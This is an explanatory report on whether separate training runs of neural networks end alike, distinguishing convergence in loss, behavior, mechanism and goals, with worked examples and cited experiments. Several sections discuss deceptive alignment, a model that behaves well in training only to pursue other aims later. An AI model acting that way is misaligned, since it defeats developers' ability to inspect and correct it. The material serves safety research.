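# Levels at which training outcomes can converge: loss, behavior, mechanism and goals

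## What it means for training runs to end alike

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with any input. The weights are set during training, not written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes on example data, so that its performance improves.

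The loss measures those mistakes. A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The loss is 0 if *p* was 1, and with a base-2 logarithm it is 1 if *p* was one half. The algorithm averages the loss over a small batch of text, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the average, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats this with the next batch.

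Before training starts, the developer fixes a recipe: the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the objective (what the loss measures), the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights) and the schedule (how many steps, and how large). A training run is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained model. Each of the publicly available Pythia language models, for example, was trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of text per step, on a collection of English documents 300 billion tokens long. The training distribution is the source of the examples, with each kind of text in its usual proportion. An input is on-distribution if it is drawn from that source as the training examples were, like a new page from the same collection, and off-distribution if inputs of its kind were rare or absent in training.

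### Why two runs of one recipe differ

A training recipe leaves some things to chance. The software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the batches, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. They kept the code, data and settings the same, so that any difference between models of one size would come from the starting weights and the makeup of the batches. Training for image recognition often adds random alterations of the example pictures and random operations inside the network, such as switching some units off at each step. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also covers these two sources of chance.

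Fixing some of the sources of randomness in training may barely reduce the variation between runs. In an experiment from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), only the starting weights varied, while the order of the data and the alterations of the pictures stayed fixed. Over 4,000 runs of 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when nothing was fixed.

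Chips also introduce randomness. A computer keeps most numbers to a limited precision and rounds after nearly every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits a long sum across thousands of lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware, whereas an ordinary processor adds the numbers from first to last. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, explains that the two can therefore give different results for identical inputs.

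Training runs on GPUs can end differently even when every random choice is fixed. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on ordinary processors with these choices fixed had identical weights after 10,000 steps. On GPUs, the weights differed within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant number of predictions. Engineers can remove this source of difference, usually with some loss of speed. DeepSeek-V4 had an end-to-end deterministic training system, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Determinism guarantees that the same seed gives the same model on the same machine, but it doesn't affect whether another seed would give a similar one.

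Training can magnify small differences between runs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, altered one slightly, and then trained both on exactly the same batches with no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later was not. Networks already trained on other data were far more stable than networks that started from random weights. Kwok and colleagues judged whether two solutions were different by blending their weights in varying proportions and checking whether the loss rose along the way. This test mostly compares weights, which are a poor guide to what a network does. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

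Outside controlled experiments, training runs differ in more than their random seeds. Two companies can train language models with broadly the same architecture and approach but different implementation details, so strictly speaking they follow different recipes.

### Path dependence

Engineers usually say that a run has converged when its loss stops falling, which is separate from whether different runs end alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses the word in the second sense, for similarity between the predictions of models that differ only in seed. It reports that between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of the Pythia runs, each model's loss kept falling while the models' predictions grew sharply less alike.

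Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their developers intend, usually call this sensitivity path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as the "sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process" and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can significantly change how the final model behaves, including on inputs unlike its training data. Path independence is the absence of this sensitivity.

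The post describes each extreme of path dependence with a list of claims. At maximum path dependence, the final model depends strongly on which circuits (sets of units and connections that do a particular job) form early. These circuits vary between runs and survive to the end of training, and the model's broad properties stay roughly constant through late training. At minimum path dependence, similar setups produce consistent outcomes and the order of learning doesn't matter. New circuits often replace old ones, and broad properties can change drastically late in training. Hebbar and Hubinger concede that these properties might vary separately, but they group them under the unproven hypothesis that a "general factor" underlies them all.

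In one of their sketches, two features, C and D, exclude each other, and which one a model acquires depends on what it learned first. If training stops there, the order of learning determines the outcome. If training continues until another component, E, forms and destroys both C and D, runs that differed halfway through end the same, and any good property that belonged to C is lost.

Hubinger had already set out two such pictures in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk. He calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim, which it can pursue later. During training, such a model acts exactly like one that shares its developers' aims, so developers cannot tell the two apart by behavior alone. Hubinger therefore asked which one training tends to produce, and he worked through the question once under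 each picture.

In the first picture, different runs can end in very different models, depending on the route each takes through training. Predicting the result means reasoning about what must be in place before a given structure can form, how many changes that takes, and how much each change improves performance. In the second picture, similar training processes all reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on, so one can predict the result by asking only which solution the training process favors among those that fit the data.

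Hubinger cited experiments supporting both high and low path dependence. He said he would "lean a little bit towards low path dependence" but regarded both as real possibilities. He treated them as mutually exclusive for convenience in the talk. When a listener asked whether the two covered every option, he answered that there was a continuum between them, and that a training process could even be predictable both from the results of similar runs and from its own early stages.

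A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post thought that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not, in which case developers could treat path dependence as a design choice. The same commenter noted that one pair of differing runs is enough to show path dependence, while ruling it out requires arguing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Another commenter expected the trouble to come mainly from reinforcement learning, where a model's behavior influences its later training data, so the effects of an early accident can compound.

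### Why safety researchers care

Anyone who releases a powerful model needs a safety assurance, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the model will not cause serious harm in its intended use. If the training recipe determines the outcome, a developer could study the training process or a few finished runs and apply the conclusions to later runs of the same recipe. If the outcome also depends on the path a run takes, a finding about one run may not hold for another, and someone has to check each finished model. That check is hard for the reason that worried Hubinger, which is that a safe model and a dangerous one can both behave well in training.

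Path independence does not by itself make training safe, because a recipe that always produces the same outcome may always produce a bad one. Hubinger concluded that training would by default favor deceptive models whether or not it is path-independent. For him, the advantage of path independence would be that one could reason about the outcome in advance.

Checks made midway through training are more useful if training is path-dependent. A half-trained model is simpler and less capable than the finished one, so some ways of examining it may work then but fail later. Hubinger added that a model inspected early enough is not yet deceptive, so it won't try to mislead the inspector. The findings will probably still hold at the end of training if early structure persists, but they may not if late training reorganizes the network. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a method that can confirm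 a question-answering model answers honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. Whether that assurance survives further training depends on whether the honest structure does. Similarly, correcting a model early by training it on deliberately difficult cases might permanently shape the final model, or it might make a shallow change that later training removes.

Low path dependence is better for consistency between laboratories, because small deviations in training matter little and there is less reason to worry that one laboratory's models will turn out aligned and another's not. Under high path dependence, a company that copied another's safe recipe with small deviations could end up with an unsafe model, and Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that laboratories might then have to follow procedures very exactly. They add that the risk may be smaller if safety and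 capability are closely coupled, because a careless copy would also perform badly and its makers would presumably notice.

So suppose a safety plan relies both on inspecting models midway through training and on one laboratory's findings holding for another's models. That plan needs the in-between case that Hubinger allowed for, in which training is consistent both over time and between runs. The post leaves open whether the two kinds of consistency tend to occur together or whether more of one tends to mean less of the other.

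### Five levels of likeness

Training runs can converge at one level and differ at another, though this report has so far treated "the outcome" of training as a single thing. In answer to a question, Hubinger said he assumed that runs converge in their behavior on the training data, but considered it unknown whether they converge to the same algorithm or behave alike on other data. One commenter on the post guessed at "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". On that view, two people can disagree about whether training was path-independent for the same pair of runs and both be right, because one is comparing loss and the other is comparing representations or behaviors.

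Anyone who claims that training runs converge therefore has to specify the level, meaning the respect in which they are comparing the runs. Safety arguments use five levels. Two runs of the same training recipe can be compared to two people who learned to drive at the same school.

- Runs converge in loss when their average error on the same data is the same. Both drivers finish the road test with four penalty points, perhaps for different faults.
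- They converge in on-distribution behavior when they give the same answers to inputs of the kind that training supplied. On the streets around the school, the two drivers signal, yield and turn at the same places.
- They converge in off-distribution behavior when they also give the same answers to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Neither driver has met ice before, and on the first frozen morning both ease off the pedal where one of them might have braked hard.
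- They converge in mechanism when the same internal computation, described at a stated degree of detail, produces their outputs. Both drivers always reach the station, but one recalls a list of turns and the other pictures a map of the town; described loosely, both are navigating from memory, and described closely they are doing different things.
- They converge in goals when the same aims direct their choices, including the reason they behave well in training. Both drivers keep to the speed limit while the examiner is in the car, one so as not to hurt anybody and the other to get the license.

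Two training runs that end alike at one level may still differ at others. An examiner who sees two equal scores on a driving test learns nothing about how either driver handles ice, and very little about why either slows down near a school. Similarly, a neural network's loss is easy to measure and its goals are not, but the harm that a safety assurance must rule out often depends on its goals. A claim that training converges therefore raises the questions of how the runs are alike and whether that likeness matters.

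## Stating the claim: which runs, which respect, how close

The claim that "training converges" is too vague to test. It could mean that two runs of one recipe end with identical weights, which almost never happens, or only that the trained models are alike in some respect, which is true of any two models. The claim becomes testable once we specify a set of runs, a level, a measure of difference at that level, and a tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as alike. For a claim about behavior, we also need to specify a set of inputs, because two models can agree on one set and differ on another.

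Let *R* stand for the set of runs, along with how likely each one is, so that drawing from *R* means training once and keeping the model that results. Fehlauer and colleagues set up their measurements this way. For them, an architecture and an optimization process together give a probability distribution over models, and each seed draws one model from it. Let *X* be the inputs, *d* the measure of difference, *ε* the tolerance, and *δ* the share of pairs that may exceed the tolerance. The claim then has this form:

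If someone draws two models *M* and *M′* from *R*, the probability that *d*(*M*, *M′*) ≤ *ε* on the inputs *X* is at least 1 − *δ*.

Setting *δ* to 0 makes the claim cover every pair, which no finite number of runs can establish for seeds in general. Small experiments give only weak support even to less strict claims. For example, if 26% of a recipe's pairs exceed the tolerance, ten independent pairs will still all fall within it about one time in twenty.

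### Which runs count

Two people can accept the same facts about a network and still disagree about whether its training converges, because they have different sets of runs in mind. This happened in the comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. One commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, arguing that replicability already provides a lot of evidence. Another offered to take the other side and pointed to an online demonstration in which a two-layer network with 500 units per layer learns to separate two classes of points.

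The demonstration uses an L1 penalty, which adds a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, pushing many weights toward zero. The network ends with a different decision boundary (the line where its answer switches from one class to the other) depending on whether it is trained with the penalty. Even if the penalty is applied for only about 100 steps, the network doesn't end with the boundary it would have reached without it, and its boundary persists for at least 5,000 steps.

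The commenter who cited the demonstration then argued that replication could not settle the question. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starting points led to the same end state, a simple nudge could still produce the rare outcome. Picking out an event that unlikely takes about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and the commenter thought 100 steps with an L1 penalty could easily supply that much. The commenter who trusted replication answered that they agreed about how training works but were using the phrase differently, and that over the runs training actually produces, "the path basically does not matter".

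In the template, the remaining disagreement is about which runs *R* includes. If *R* contains only different seeds of one recipe, the chance that two runs in this thought experiment end differently is about 2 in 10¹⁵, and the claim of convergence holds for any sensible *δ*. If half the runs in *R* also get the nudge, and the nudge always works, then half of all pairs contain one nudged run and one ordinary run, so the claim fails for the same network at any *δ* below one half.

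Replication therefore gives good evidence about how much outcomes depend on the seed, but almost none about how much they depend on nudges. An experimenter would need around a quadrillion runs to see the rare outcome by chance. Hebbar and Hubinger list variance across seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the setup and sensitivity to early interventions as separate properties. They define path dependence as sensitivity to the details of training, which covers all three, so the wording of their definition favors the commenter with the L1 example. But a developer who plans to rerun an unchanged recipe may care only about variance across seeds.

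Nudges also affect language models, though the effect on loss can be small. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs that shared their starting weights and data order. One run in each pair briefly used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Across five pairs of models with 162 million parameters, 320 early updates with weight decay lowered the final loss by an average of 0.0172 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, a nudged run and its partner that differed by this average would not count as alike in loss.

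The timing of a change matters too. At each of three model sizes, Arefin and colleagues found that weight decay during the first 10% of training improved the final loss, while starting it 60% of the way through made the loss worse. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studied small algorithmic tasks on which networks fit their training examples long before they get new ones right. Temporary changes in weight decay had less and less influence on which solution a network reached, but they could still change when it began to generalize. "Small changes to the recipe" is therefore too vague a description of *R*, and the claim has to specify which changes it covers and when they happen.

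A claim of convergence also has to specify when the runs are compared. Arefin and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, applying weight decay for the first 44% of training. When they switched it off, the model's loss was 0.26 nats worse than in an otherwise identical run without decay. The model trained with decay overtook the other 73% of the way through training and finished 0.0275 nats better. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the two runs have converged in loss by the end of training, but not when the decay stops.

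Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, recommend comparing runs that share a seed and differ in one stated change. An experimenter might clear the optimizer's momentum (a running average of recent gradients) or swap the order of two stretches of data. They note that researchers often don't report whether they reset momentum between training phases or exactly how they ordered the data. Without those details, a reader can't tell which set of runs a result is about.

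How to treat failed runs is another choice. For *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers trained eight language models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the losses of the five good runs are all within 0.04 nats of each other. All 10 pairs of good runs meet that tolerance, but only 10 of the 28 pairs among all eight runs do. The researchers separated the failures by quality alone, before computing the measures they were studying, and they reported the results for all eight. That is a reasonable way to study what successful models have in common, but it can't support a claim that the recipe converges in loss, because they chose the good runs by their loss.

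### Measures, tolerances and inputs

Two similar-sounding measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches.

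Mutlu specified in advance that a pair would count as matched if both accuracies were at least 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this test within 10,000 steps of the shared phase. The networks in matched pairs gave different answers to about 3.1% of the test pictures, roughly 15 times the permitted gap in accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, and two networks can make the same number on different pictures. Mutlu's "behavioral matching" is therefore closer to convergence in loss than to convergence in behavior. The result also depends on when the networks are compared. Mutlu compared each matched pair at the earliest checkpoint where it passed. At the fixed endpoint of 10,000 steps, the average accuracy gap across all 20 pairs was 0.252 points, above the 0.2-point limit.

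For language models, Fehlauer and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give the next token *s* probabilities *p*(*s*) and *p′*(*s*) at one position in a text, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*)/*p′*(*s*)]. It is 0 when the two predictions are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and the first model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is about 0.23 nats. A measure that compared only the models' top choices would show no difference.

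Other researchers have compared seeds by the correlation between the models' predictions, but Fehlauer and colleagues explain how that can mislead. If two models ignored context and predicted each word from its overall frequency, but one model's probabilities were more spread out, their scores would correlate almost perfectly even though their predictions differed. Two untrained models both give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions are very similar, but the correlation between them is close to zero because each model's scores vary across tokens only by random noise.

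Averaging over inputs can also hide differences. Pythia models trained from different seeds made similar predictions for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for infrequent tokens were less alike after training than before. A claim of convergence could therefore hold for average text but fail for rare words.

Averaging over runs causes a similar problem when models fall into distinct clusters, a possibility that Hebbar and Hubinger raise. They imagine a model that answers five related reasoning questions either all "yes" or all "no". If each run is equally likely to land in either cluster, two runs disagree on 2.5 questions on average, the same as if each model answered every question by a separate coin flip. But two clustered models agree on all five questions half the time, while two coin-flipping models do so only once in 32 times. The template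 therefore uses the share of pairs within the tolerance, not the average difference between runs.

There is no natural place to set the tolerance. *Speculation on Path Dependance in Large Language Models* says its own definitions of "low" and "high" path dependence "seem somewhat arbitrary". One option is to base the tolerance on the variation between seeds. *Through the Looking Glass* treated the range among its five good seeds as noise and called two models equal if their ranges overlapped. That works for judging whether a change to the recipe had an effect, but it would be circular for judging whether seeds converge, because the tolerance would come from the same variation it is meant to judge. For that, the tolerance has to come from elsewhere, such as the smallest difference that would matter to someone using the model.

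*Insignificance of SGD Noise in Online Learning* proposes the Golden Path Hypothesis, which is a fairly complete claim. Small random batches make each training step a noisy estimate of the best direction. The hypothesis is that if a run starts with high noise and the noise later drops, then shortly after the drop its loss follows the curve of a run that had low noise from the beginning, and the two runs end up computing similar functions. This specifies which runs to compare and compares them in two respects, loss and the function computed. The paper acknowledges that the hypothesis fails in a variety of settings. Testing it would still require numerical definitions of "shortly after" and "similar".

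### One claim for each level

The table below fills in the template for each level. Every row uses runs of one language-model recipe with different seeds, and a *δ* of 5%. The tolerances are only illustrations.

| Level | Measure of difference | Inputs | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gap between the two average losses | New text from the training source | 0.01 nats |
| On-distribution behavior | Average KL divergence between next-token predictions | New text from the training source | 0.05 nats |
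| Off-distribution behavior | Share of questions that get different answers | Sums with longer numbers than any in the training data | 2% |
| Mechanism | One minus the similarity of internal activity at named layers | A fixed set of test passages | 0.05 |
| Goals | Whether different aims best explain the two models' choices | Situations in which the candidate aims favor different choices | No mismatch |

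In full, the first row's claim is that two seeds of this recipe have at least a 95% probability of reaching average losses on new text within 0.01 nats of each other. An experimenter could check this in an afternoon if the models already existed. Each row further down is harder to check. The mechanism row resembles a measure that Mutlu used, on which the matched digit networks scored an average of 0.139, where 0 means perfect agreement, so they would fail that row. Other possible measures of mechanism might give a different result. The goals row has no agreed measure, and it can't have one until there is an account of what a goal is.

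### Red squares and blue circles

A small example shows how the levels come apart. The training data consist of red squares, which have the label 1, and blue circles, which have the label 0. Color and shape always go together, so a model can learn either one and get every training example right. Four models do this in different ways:

- Model A has one unit that detects red.
- Model B has one unit that detects squares.
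- Model C has one unit that detects blue, and it inverts the result.
- Model D detects red like model A, but with two units that each respond at half strength.

Let *h* be 1 when a model's detector is on and 0 when it is off. For D, *h* is the sum of its two units, which each contribute 0.5. Models A, B and D calculate *z* = 9.19*h* − 4.595, and C calculates *z* = 4.595 − 9.19*h*. All four give label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which is 0.99 when *z* is 4.595 and 0.01 when *z* is −4.595. Each model therefore gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on every training example, so its loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

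The table shows the probability that each model gives to label 1. For the last two rows, an experimenter has deleted one unit from each model by fixing its output at zero.

| Input | A | B | C | D | Models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square (training) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | All four |
| Blue circle (training) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | All four |
| Blue square (colors swapped) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A, C and D |
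| Red circle (colors swapped) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | A, C and D |
| Grey square | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | A with D; B with C |
| Grey circle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | A, B and D |
| Red square, one unit deleted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | A and B |
| Blue circle, one unit deleted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | A, B and D |

All four models converge in loss and in on-distribution behavior, with a tolerance of zero. When the colors are swapped, B answers differently from the other three. Nothing in the training data determines whether a blue square should get label 1, so there is no loss to compare on that input, but we can still compare the models' answers. If the developer meant the label to stand for "red", B has learned the wrong rule, and this can't be detected from its perfect training record.

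A and C would look the same if they were tested only on swapped colors. They differ on grey shapes, because A treats anything that isn't red as a 0 and C treats anything that isn't blue as a 1. So whether two models seem to converge off-distribution can depend on which unfamiliar inputs are tested.

A and D give the same probability for every color and shape, so they differ only after a deletion. Without its one unit, A gives label 1 a probability of 0.01 for every input. D still has half its signal, so it gives red squares 0.50, which is a guess. Deletion can also miss a difference in mechanism. On training inputs, A and B still agree after losing their units, because each has lost its only source of information, although one detected color and the other shape.

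Whether two of these models share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. A, C and D all decide by color, but only A and D respond to red, and no two of the four match unit by unit. The title of a conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings*, suggests that something similar can happen in networks that learn on their own. The study trained networks on three simple tasks, including modular addition and handwritten digits, by two routes. In one, the network improved on training and test examples together, and in the other, it got test examples right only after a long period of extra training.

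### Which levels entail which

Two models that carry out the same full computation, with the same rounding and the same random choices, produce the same outputs on every input, familiar or not. They therefore have the same loss on the training distribution. Models that match only under a looser description of their mechanism can behave differently. For example, A and C both decide by color but disagree about every grey shape.

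None of the steps works in reverse. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal behavior, even on the training data. Suppose model E gives the right label a probability of 0.4 on red squares and 0.99 on blue circles, and model F does the opposite. If the two kinds of example are equally common, both models have an average loss of about 0.46 nats. But E answers 0 to everything and F answers 1 to everything, so they disagree on every input. Two models with much lower loss can disagree less, and the maximum disagreement can be calculated. Similarly, A and B behave the same on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones, and A and D behave the same on every input but use different mechanisms.

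The choice of measure also affects what a match between two models implies. Models that assign identical probabilities also have identical losses, but models that give identical answers can have different losses. If one model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60, both answer correctly, but their losses are 0.01 and 0.51 nats.

Even the steps that are certain hold only for exact identity. A claim with a tolerance allows small differences, and a small difference in computation can cause a large difference in behavior when a model is close to a threshold. After its deletion, D is exactly tied between the two labels on red squares, so a tiny change to one weight would tip it to one of them. Inferring "nearly the same answers" from "nearly the same computation" therefore requires showing how much a difference at one level can grow at the next.

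Goals don't fit anywhere in this sequence, because two systems can share a goal without sharing behavior or mechanism. Two drivers who both want to reach the station by noon will take different roads if one believes the bridge is closed, and one may follow a list of turns while the other pictures a map. The same behavior doesn't guarantee the same goal either, since a driver who cares about safety and one who only wants a license both keep to the speed limit in front of the examiner. Whether an identical full computation guarantees identical goals depends on whether a goal is purely a matter of what a model computes.

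Convergence at one of the five levels doesn't guarantee convergence at the levels below it. Evidence that two models share a goal wouldn't show that they will act alike, because action also depends on what each model believes and can do. Two models that both aim to keep a factory's costs down might behave very differently around a fire hazard if only one has learned how much a fire costs.

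## Checking loss and answers on familiar inputs

Loss is the easiest level to check, and the one where training runs match most closely. For language models, the PolyPythias suite shows how often runs fail to match in loss. It contains 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Van der Wal and colleagues searched the suite for outliers using each finished model's accuracy on four tests where models of every size beat random guessing. They flagged a run if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were flagged, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

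This is good evidence that the recipe succeeds with most seeds, but weaker evidence about how closely the runs agree. The paper measures stability mainly through accuracy and gives no figure for the spread in final loss. It also bases its tolerance for outliers on the spread among the seeds themselves, so the outlier rule can't show that the non-outlier runs are close together.

The two outliers among the 50 models are a bigger problem because both occurred at the same size. Of the 45 possible pairs of 410-million-parameter models, 17 include at least one outlier, or about 38%. If a claim of convergence in loss allows 5% of pairs to exceed the tolerance, and the outliers' losses miss that tolerance, the claim fails at that size even if the other eight models match perfectly. Because both failures came from one size, the suite can't show whether larger models fail more often.

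The weights of the two outlier runs showed problems before their scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers skipped one and fell back to an earlier one. The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which limits its usefulness.

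In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) later estimated how far each training example in some of the same runs moved the weights toward their final values. Seed 3 at 410 million parameters was anomalous by this measure too.

### How much of the spread is real

Part of the difference between two runs' scores comes from which examples are in the test set, not from the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes 60,000 runs of one image-recognition recipe, each lasting 64 passes through the data. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when the 10,000 test images were split into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

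The standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was about 0.15 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.033 points on an unlimited test set from the same source. A higher score was therefore mostly luck with the particular test images.

Some recipes are much less consistent. The same paper describes 1,000 runs of further training on paraphrase recognition for each of two language models, BERT-base and BERT-large. The same kind of estimate gives a standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large. Runs often agree in average error, but researchers have to measure this for each recipe.

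A claim about loss also has to specify whether it concerns the training examples or new ones from the same source. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. Under one recipe with a low learning rate (the size of each training step), the classifiers got more than 99.5% of the training images right at every starting size. On new images, accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest.

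Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged, but a well-tuned recipe removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. These runs differed by a deliberate change to the recipe, not only by seed, but they still show that models can match on the training examples and differ greatly on other pictures of the same kind. Below, "loss" means average loss over the distribution the data comes from, which experimenters estimate from new examples.

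### What equal loss implies about behavior

Even a perfect predictor has some loss. If a text records fair coin flips, the best prediction gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on every flip. A model's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest achievable average loss. Equal loss limits how far two models can disagree only if their excess loss is small.

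To derive the limit, let *p* be the true distribution of the next token in a given context and *M* a model's prediction there. The model's excess loss *e* is the KL divergence from *p* to *M*, averaged over contexts. We measure disagreement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. In the earlier KL example, which compared 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3.

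1. In each context, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance between *p* and *M* to at most √(KL/2), with the divergence in nats.
2. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Averaged over contexts, the distance between *p* and *M* is therefore at most √(*e*/2).
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between models *M* and *M′* is at most the distance from *M* to *p* plus the distance from *p* to *M′*. If both models have excess loss *e*, their average distance from each other is at most 2√(*e*/2).

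If *e* is 0.02 nats, each model's average distance from the truth is at most 0.1, so the average distance between the two models is at most 0.2. If *e* is 0.5 nats, the limit on the distance between them rises to 1, which is true of any two models.

In the coin-flip example, the distance between two models can come close to the limit. Suppose one model always gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another always gives it 0.4. Each has an excess loss of about 0.0204 nats, and the distance between them is 0.2, while the formula allows at most 0.202. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the models have the same excess loss, about 0.51 nats, but make opposite predictions about every flip.

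Nobody can measure the excess loss of a real language model exactly, because nobody knows how predictable human text is, but comparing it with a better model gives a minimum. If a larger model's loss on the same text is 0.3 nats lower, the smaller model's excess loss is at least 0.3 nats, and the limit on the distance between two such models is no lower than 0.77. Two runs that both end at a loss of 2.50 nats could therefore be very similar or very different.

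The limit also weakens for long answers, because it applies to one token at a time and the excess loss of a passage is the sum over its tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a passage of 25 tokens (a sentence or two) has an excess loss of 0.5 nats, so the limit on the difference between the models' distributions over whole passages is already 1.

Two models can also give different answers when the distance between their probabilities is small. The two models at 0.6 and 0.4 are only 0.2 apart, but if each has to name the likelier side, they disagree every time. This happens when the leading options are nearly tied. If a model's first choice leads its second by more than twice the distance between the two models, both models have the same first choice.

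### Rare behavior barely moves the average

Suppose two models make identical predictions except on one input in a million. On that input, the first model gives the correct continuation a probability of one half, and the second gives it about 1 in 44,000. Their losses on that input differ by 10 nats, which is very large for a single prediction. Their average losses differ by 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001 nats. The illustrative tolerance for loss in the previous section was 0.01 nats, a thousand times larger.

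Measuring the average more precisely wouldn't solve the problem, because the test data may not contain the input at all. If a kind of input occurs once in a million, a random sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of containing none. A service that answered 100 million requests a day from the same distribution would receive about 100 such inputs daily.

Low average excess loss limits how often large failures can occur, but it doesn't rule them out. A model with an average excess loss of 0.02 nats could have 10 nats of excess loss on one input in 500 and none on the others. To rule out a 10-nat failure on one input in a million from the average alone, a developer would have to know that the average is below 0.00001 nats. Safety assurances about rare harmful responses therefore have to rest on a direct search for those responses. The problem is worse for inputs that never appeared in training,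 since they don't enter the average at all.

### Agreement on individual inputs

The natural way to check on-distribution behavior is to compare the models' answers one by one. Van der Wal and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two models each choose all four options on a test equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of the questions.

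They compared each seed with seed 0 of the same size. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there for the rest of training. They suspect that the early peak is an artifact of all the models choosing the same wrong answers before they have learned much. So seeds with generally consistent accuracy still answered many of the questions differently. This is only an approximate test of on-distribution behavior, because the questions come from exams and other benchmarks rather than a sample of the training text.

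The 60,000 image classifiers gave different answers on individual pictures but had similar average accuracy, because their mistakes on different pictures were nearly independent across the test set. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Over 10,000 pictures, a run's extra mistakes on some are offset by fewer mistakes on others, so the totals are almost the same.

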